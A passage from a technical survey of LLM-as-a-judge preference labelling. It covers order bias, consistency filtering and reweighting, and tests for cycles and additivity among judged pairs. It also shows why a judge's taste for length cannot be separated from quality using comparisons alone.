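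More calls to the same judge help if its verdicts are random. The checklist method averages 25 scores per item, and the experimenters also tried 3, 5 and 10. The number made little difference on two benchmarks. On a third, FollowBench, fewer than 25 scores gave less consistent gains, with the clearest losses on constraints about content and situation. The procedure took 92 hours with 25 scores on a machine with eight graphics processors, compared with 40 hours with five. A developer could save much of this time by making the extra calls only on ambiguous pairs.

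If the noise is independent, both calls on a pair can be repeated until the two verdicts agree. Every pair then gets a label, so the mix of pairs doesn't change, and each label has the same doubled log-odds as an ordinary filtered label. At b = 2, this takes an average of about 9.5 calls for equally good responses and 2.3 for a gap of 4. A judge that always repeats its answers would never reach agreement on a close pair, so the procedure needs a limit on the number of attempts.

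Soft labels keep every pair without extra calls. If the judge's token probabilities are available and not too extreme, averaging the log-odds over both orders gives a close pair a small gap. Label smoothing, one of the baselines used by Gao and colleagues, is cruder. It assumes that every label has the same probability of being right, 0.6 in their case, so it weakens clear preferences as much as doubtful ones.

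Another option is to keep the filter but give more weight to the kinds of pairs it removes most often. Each retained pair gets a weight of one divided by its probability of surviving. At b = 2, the weight is 4.8 for equally good responses, 3.4 for a gap of 1 and 1.1 for a gap of 4. In the length example with a noisy judge, this would restore the original proportions of 10% and 90%. The labels' log-odds would still be doubled. The estimates would also be noisier, because the few close pairs that survive would have a large influence.

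These weights require an estimate of each pair's gap. A simpler version weights pairs by a category the developer can observe, such as task type. If the filter keeps 80% of coding pairs and 20% of creative writing pairs, weights of 1.25 and 5 restore the balance between the two, but the balance between close and clear pairs within each category remains distorted.

Reweighting can't recover a kind of pair that filtering removes entirely. In the four-response example, the judge is inconsistent on every comparison among A, B and C, so none of those pairs remain to be reweighted. Zhu and colleagues suggest querying pairs whose feature differences have poor coverage, but with this judge, new pairs help only if their gaps exceed 0.8. If the missing feature is clarity, a developer could write a version of a response with several unclear passages instead of one. The judge may then pick the clearer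 version in both orders, and the reward model can apply what it learns to smaller differences.

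## Whether the repaired labels fit one reward

Even when order no longer influences the labels, a single reward fits them only if the judge's preferences contain no cycles and the log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. Most researchers test only for cycles, since that requires only the judge's verdicts. They find few cycles, but the number depends heavily on which comparisons they include and how they treat ties.

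### Cycles among consistent pairs

Zarei and colleagues had four summaries of each of their 200 articles, giving four triples per article and 800 in total. The judges could not declare a tie. The researchers called a triple decided if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, and they searched the decided triples for cycles.

| Judge | Article first: decided triples | Article first: cycles | Summaries first: decided triples | Summaries first: cycles |
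|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 117 | 0 | 274 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 321 | 0 | 161 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 315 | 1 | 127 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 352 | 6 | 365 | 4 |

The highest rate of cyclic triples is 1.7%, for GPT-OSS-120b with the article first. If coin tosses decided the winners, a quarter of the triples would be cyclic, because two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle. The consistent verdicts therefore follow some systematic preference. The samples are small, though, and Zarei and colleagues note that zero cycles in 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

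Between 54% and 85% of the triples are missing from these rates. A triple is decided only if all three of its pairs are consistent, so the share of decided triples falls much faster than the share of consistent pairs. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 was consistent on 47% of pairs but on all three pairs of only 15% of triples. Consistency filtering would still keep the consistent pairs from undecided triples in the training data, and these pairs can form longer cycles that a count of triples misses. For example, the judge may consistently prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but reverse its verdicts on A against C and B against D when the order changes. The retained pairs then form a cycle of four responses, although no triple is decided.

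### How filtering makes the survivors look coherent

The judge's inconsistent pairs are also the most likely to be part of cycles. In the earlier model, each comparison has a fixed error that both orders share, and a preference survives the filter only if its log-odds, including that error, are larger in absolute value than the order term b. Around a cycle from A to B to C and back to A, the rewards cancel and only the three errors remain. All three preferences survive only if the log-odds of each exceed |b|, so the errors must add up to more than 3|b|, and filtering therefore hides most cycles when the order effect is strong.

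For example, suppose three responses have reward gaps of 1, 1 and 2, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Without an order effect, every triple is decided and 4.1% are cyclic. If the judge has the same preferences about content but an order effect of b = 1, only 23% are decided, and 0.3% of those are cyclic.

Real judgments show a similar difference. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of three closely matched models to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, in both orders. On 217 instructions, the judge favoured the same answer in both orders for all three pairs, and its preferences formed a cycle on only one (0.5%). On the other 588, they averaged the judge's preferences over the two orders and found 22 cycles (3.7%), which a developer who looked only at the consistent instructions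 would miss.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict raised the number of consistent instructions from 217 to 301, but also raised the number of cycles among the rest from 22 to 46. One plausible explanation is that reasoning pushes the judge's probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the judge then reverses its verdict when the responses are swapped, its averaged preference is very close to one half, and tiny differences decide the winner.

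### Cycles in averaged preferences

Averaging gives every pair a preference, so every triple can be tested for cycles. Under the order-term model, exact averages contain no cycles. Any remaining cycle must therefore come from something else, such as errors specific to a comparison, an order effect that differs between the two responses, or chance.

Xu and colleagues averaged token probabilities over both orders, making two calls per order. They tested four sets of three models, chosen by how far apart the models were on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. They counted cycles twice, first treating any average above one half as a win, and then treating averages between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties.

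| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo: no ties | GPT-4-Turbo: with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo: no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo: with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps large | 0.25% | 3.98% | 1.12% | 21.37% |
| Large step, then small | 1.24% | 5.96% | 0.25% | 22.48% |
| Small step, then large | 0.99% | 3.98% | 1.86% | 22.86% |
| Both steps small | 2.86% | 8.45% | 1.99% | 20.87% |

For GPT-4-Turbo, violations are most common among closely matched models, as the error model above would predict.

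The counts with ties are a poor test of a single reward because they include patterns that a single reward can produce, such as A tied with B, B tied with C, and A beating C. If the reward gaps are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.16, the probabilities are 0.52, 0.52 and 0.54, so the first two pairs count as ties and the third as a win. The triple counts as a violation even though its log-odds add exactly, as a single reward requires. GPT-3.5-Turbo produces many more of these patterns because it reverses its choice so often when the order is swapped that most of its averages are near one half.

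The same problem affects the count of intransitive triples on MT-Bench in Wang and colleagues' work on averaging probabilities. When they combined separate verdicts from the two orders, 22% to 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's triples were intransitive, compared with 2% to 4% when they averaged the probabilities first. For GPT-4o, the rates were 2.2% to 2.6% with separate verdicts and 0.3% to 0.7% with averaging. Their definition requires A to beat C whenever A beats B and B ties with C. A judge with b = 0.8 that always gives the more probable verdict can violate this even if its rewards are coherent. With rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C, it picks A over B in both orders, but its verdicts on the other two pairs change with the order, so those pairs count as ties. Averaging first probably reduces cycles, but some of the difference comes from having fewer ties.

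In experiments by Xu and colleagues, balancing the orders also reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with a single call in random order, with ties included in the count. GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations rose slightly, probably because averaging turned many of its confident verdicts into ties.

Cycles become even rarer when researchers average over prompts. Xu and colleagues found none in the overall win rates of 20 models. But errors on individual prompts can cancel out in the overall win rate and still remain in the training data.

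### Removing cycles from training data

*ELSPR* (2025) describes a method for finding and removing cyclic preferences before the data are used to train a judge. For each prompt, the method draws a graph in which each response is a point and an arrow joins each pair that was compared. The arrow runs in one direction if the verdicts from the two orders of presentation agree, and both ways, representing a tie, if they disagree.

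The method then finds strongly connected components, which are groups of responses where a path of arrows leads from any response to any other. Non-transitivity is the share of responses in these groups. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, the share was 67.96%.

That figure is not comparable with the 1.7% of triples that Zarei and colleagues found. Suppose a judge ranks five responses the same way in both orders, except that its choice between the best and the worst changes when their order is swapped. That pair gets a two-way arrow, which leads from the worst response back to the best. All five responses then belong to one component and non-transitivity is 100%, although nine of the ten comparisons fully agree with the ranking. The measure also counts order effects as non-transitivity, because such reversals create the two-way arrows.

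Removing the problematic comparisons cut the data by about 20%. Training on the rest reduced non-transitivity from 64.28% to 50.50%, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. To control for the smaller amount of data, the experimenters also trained a model after removing comparisons at random. Most of the filtering experiments lack this control.

The contrast between the two gains suggests that a judge can become much more coherent without becoming much more accurate. It also weakens the proposal in *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) to measure a judge's ability by its transitivity. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a counterexample. Without ties, it produced fewer cycles than GPT-4-Turbo on the most closely matched models, even though order influenced its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues suspect that once averaging had removed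 the order effect, other fixed biases decided the winner, such as a preference for longer answers, and a judge that always follows that preference never produces a cycle.

### Testing whether log-odds add

Preferences without cycles can still violate additivity, so a test of additivity has to use the size of the probabilities.

For three responses, let L_AB be the judge's log-odds for A over B, averaged over both orders. The residual is

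e = L_AB + L_BC − L_AC.

If a single reward produced the preferences and the order-term model holds, the residual e is zero apart from noise. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.75, e is log 3 + log 2 − log 3 = 0.69. The inputs must be averaged log-odds, because swap-averaged probabilities give a nonzero residual even for a judge with coherent rewards.

Comparing every pair of n responses to a prompt gives (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent checks. That is three checks for four responses, one for three and none for two, so a developer with only two responses per prompt would have to collect extra comparisons to run the test.

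Noise is the main obstacle when the log-odds come from repeated verdicts. If the judge's probabilities are around 0.82 in one order and 0.38 in the other, ten calls per order on each pair give the residual a standard error of about 0.9, which is larger than the violation in the example. Reducing it to 0.2 takes about 200 calls per order. Using token probabilities avoids many of these calls if the probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, a developer can pool many triples and check whether the residuals vary more than noise would explain.

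Xu and colleagues built a related measure, soft non-transitivity deviation. It uses the log-odds of two pairs to predict the probability for the third,

predicted P(A beats B) = σ(L_AC − L_BC),

and repeats this for each pair in the triple. It then averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, which is zero when they match and grows as they move apart. This measure gives little weight to differences between extreme probabilities. A prediction of 0.999 against an observed 0.99 is an error of 2.3 in log-odds but hardly changes the divergence. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which appears to be a misprint.)

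The average deviation for GPT-4-Turbo rose from 0.112 when both steps between the models were large to 0.143 when both were small. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it was about 0.26 in every set, even though there were few cycles. But these values include part of the order effect, because the formula calculates the deviation before averaging over calls. If the first response in each of the three comparisons gains b, the residual is b even when the rewards are coherent. A cleaner test would average the log-odds over both orders first.

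Violations of additivity also appear in overall win rates. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, its own answers had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. If each model had a single score, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Claude 3 Opus would also be 0.68, but the observed rate was 0.72. The difference is small, and averaging probabilities over prompts with different reward gaps can produce such a difference even if individual preferences are additive.

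### Why a perfect fit can include a taste for length

Even if the labels pass every test and one reward reproduces them exactly, that reward may still combine the quality of a response with some other trait that the judge favors. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that comparisons alone can't separate the two.

Let response i have quality q_i and length x_i, and let c be the judge's taste for length. With i first, the log-odds are

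q_i − q_j + c(x_i − x_j) + b.

Now add δx_i to the quality of every response and subtract δ from c, for any number δ:

(q_i + δx_i) − (q_j + δx_j) + (c − δ)(x_i − x_j) + b = q_i − q_j + c(x_i − x_j) + b.

The data determine only the sum q_i + cx_i, up to a constant, where q_i is the quality of response i, x_i is its length, and c is the weight the judge gives to length. A judge that favors length as well as quality therefore produces the same preference probabilities as a judge that scores only quality, if longer responses are correspondingly better in the second case.

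The order term b doesn't have this problem. Swapping two responses changes which one benefits from b but leaves their length, formatting, tone and other fixed traits unchanged, so comparisons in both orders identify b.

The sum q_i + cx_i gives each response a single number, so labels based on it contain no cycles and their log-odds add across comparisons. These labels can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and a reward model trained on them will learn the preference for length as part of the reward. Averaging, filtering and subtracting b do not remove this preference.

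The experimenters confirmed the result on 48 sets of real verdicts. For each set, they fixed c at different values, refitted everything else and compared how well the model fit the verdicts. The log-likelihood changed by 0.0000 between values of c, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

Top-k recall, the share of the five best answers that are ranked in the top five, measures how much this matters for finding the best answers. Five of the 30 answers in each pool contained only true statements, and some answers had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. Averaged over the five judges that clearly favored elaboration, recall was 0.61 with both naive win counting and a majority vote over both orders, and 0.85 with a correction for length.

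The equal results show that balancing the order does not reduce the errors due to elaboration. They do not show that swapping is useless against order effects, because the full data already contained every pair in both orders, which balanced naive counting from the start.

The correction assumes that length and quality are unrelated, and it worked in these pools because they were designed that way. Elsewhere, longer answers can be better. On SummEval, people tended to give longer summaries higher scores, and the same correction reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between quality and length reached a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the settings.

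A small set of trusted labels can help a developer decide whether to apply the correction. The paper tests a rule that applies it only if the corrected ranking agrees with these labels at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, the rule never applied the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality, in 6,000 decisions for each number of comparisons. But even with 40 trusted comparisons, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading.

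### The same content at two lengths

The invariance holds because each response has its own quality and only one length. If a short and a long version of the same content have the same quality q, the quality cancels when the judge compares them. If the lengths differ by one unit, the log-odds for the longer version are c + b when it comes first and c − b when it comes second, which average to c.

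The experimenters made pairs of this kind by elaborating on short answers, then had four open-weight judges compare all the versions with one another. In the table, information about c is the change in log-likelihood when c is moved by up to 1 from its estimate and everything else is refitted.

| Number of contents, each in two versions | Information if each version has its own quality | Information if both versions share one quality |
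|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

The verdicts are the same in both columns, so the gain comes entirely from assuming that two versions have equal quality, which has to be established outside the comparisons. The assumption is reasonable in the experiment because the added clauses contained no information. If a longer version also explained a point more clearly, c would include a real improvement, and subtracting c would penalize useful detail.

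The measured effect of length also depends on how the experimenters add it. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated version in every pair with equal content, but it penalized answers padded with obvious filler. A developer who used filler to measure its length bias would wrongly infer that it penalizes elaboration too. The design therefore estimates a judge's response to one kind of rewriting, and each suspected bias needs its own set of versions.

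### How often consistent verdicts are wrong

Agreement between the two orders can still be useful evidence that a verdict is right. How useful depends on the judge, and figures published by Wang and colleagues allow rough estimates for two judges.

When GPT-4o reasoned first and had no tie option, its two probabilities for a RewardBench pair differed by 0.086 on average. Nearly all its probabilities after reasoning are close to 0 or 1, so it must have reversed its verdict on about 9% of pairs when the order was swapped. Its accuracy was 88.4%, counting each reversal as half a point, so its consistent verdicts must have been right about 92% of the time. Picking winners from the averaged probabilities raised accuracy only to 88.6%, so the winners on reversed pairs were right only slightly more than half the time. For this judge, consistency filtering would have removed some nearly random labels.

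But the judge was also consistently wrong on about 7% of all pairs. These pairs account for almost two thirds of its errors, and no filter based on order can detect them.

In contrast, Llama-3.1-8B's two scores for a pair differed by 0.68 on average with reasoning and a tie option, so it probably changed its verdict on roughly 70% of pairs. If so, its consistent verdicts were right about 72% of the time, and averaging the probabilities picked the right winner on about 73% of the remaining pairs. Filtering would have discarded most of the data without making the labels more accurate. This estimate is less certain because Llama's probabilities are more spread out and some changes involve ties.

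The most serious errors occur when a fixed preference of the judge conflicts with the right answer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tests this on LLMBar's 419 pairs, including some in which the worse response looks better on the surface. GPT-4o-mini judged every pair in both orders. It agreed with the human label on 94% of ordinary pairs, but on only 58% of pairs in the adversarial set Neighbor and 63% in another, Manual.

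Length explains much of the failure. In the Neighbor set, the longer response was the right choice in 13% of pairs, but the judge chose it in 40%, so it wrongly chose the longer response in at least 27% of pairs. A model that used human labels to correct for length and formatting raised agreement to 86% on Neighbor and 80% on Manual, and left it almost unchanged at 93% on ordinary pairs. The results do not separate consistent verdicts from reversals, so they don't give the exact share of consistent errors. But a constant order effect would not favour the longer response when every pair appears in both orders.

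Liu, Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit when judges score one text at a time. They adjusted a judge's scores so that each score appeared as often as it did in human ratings. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on a set of stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval. They concluded that the main problem was a difference between the judge's standards and people's, rather than an overuse of certain scores, and that this kind of calibration does not change that difference.
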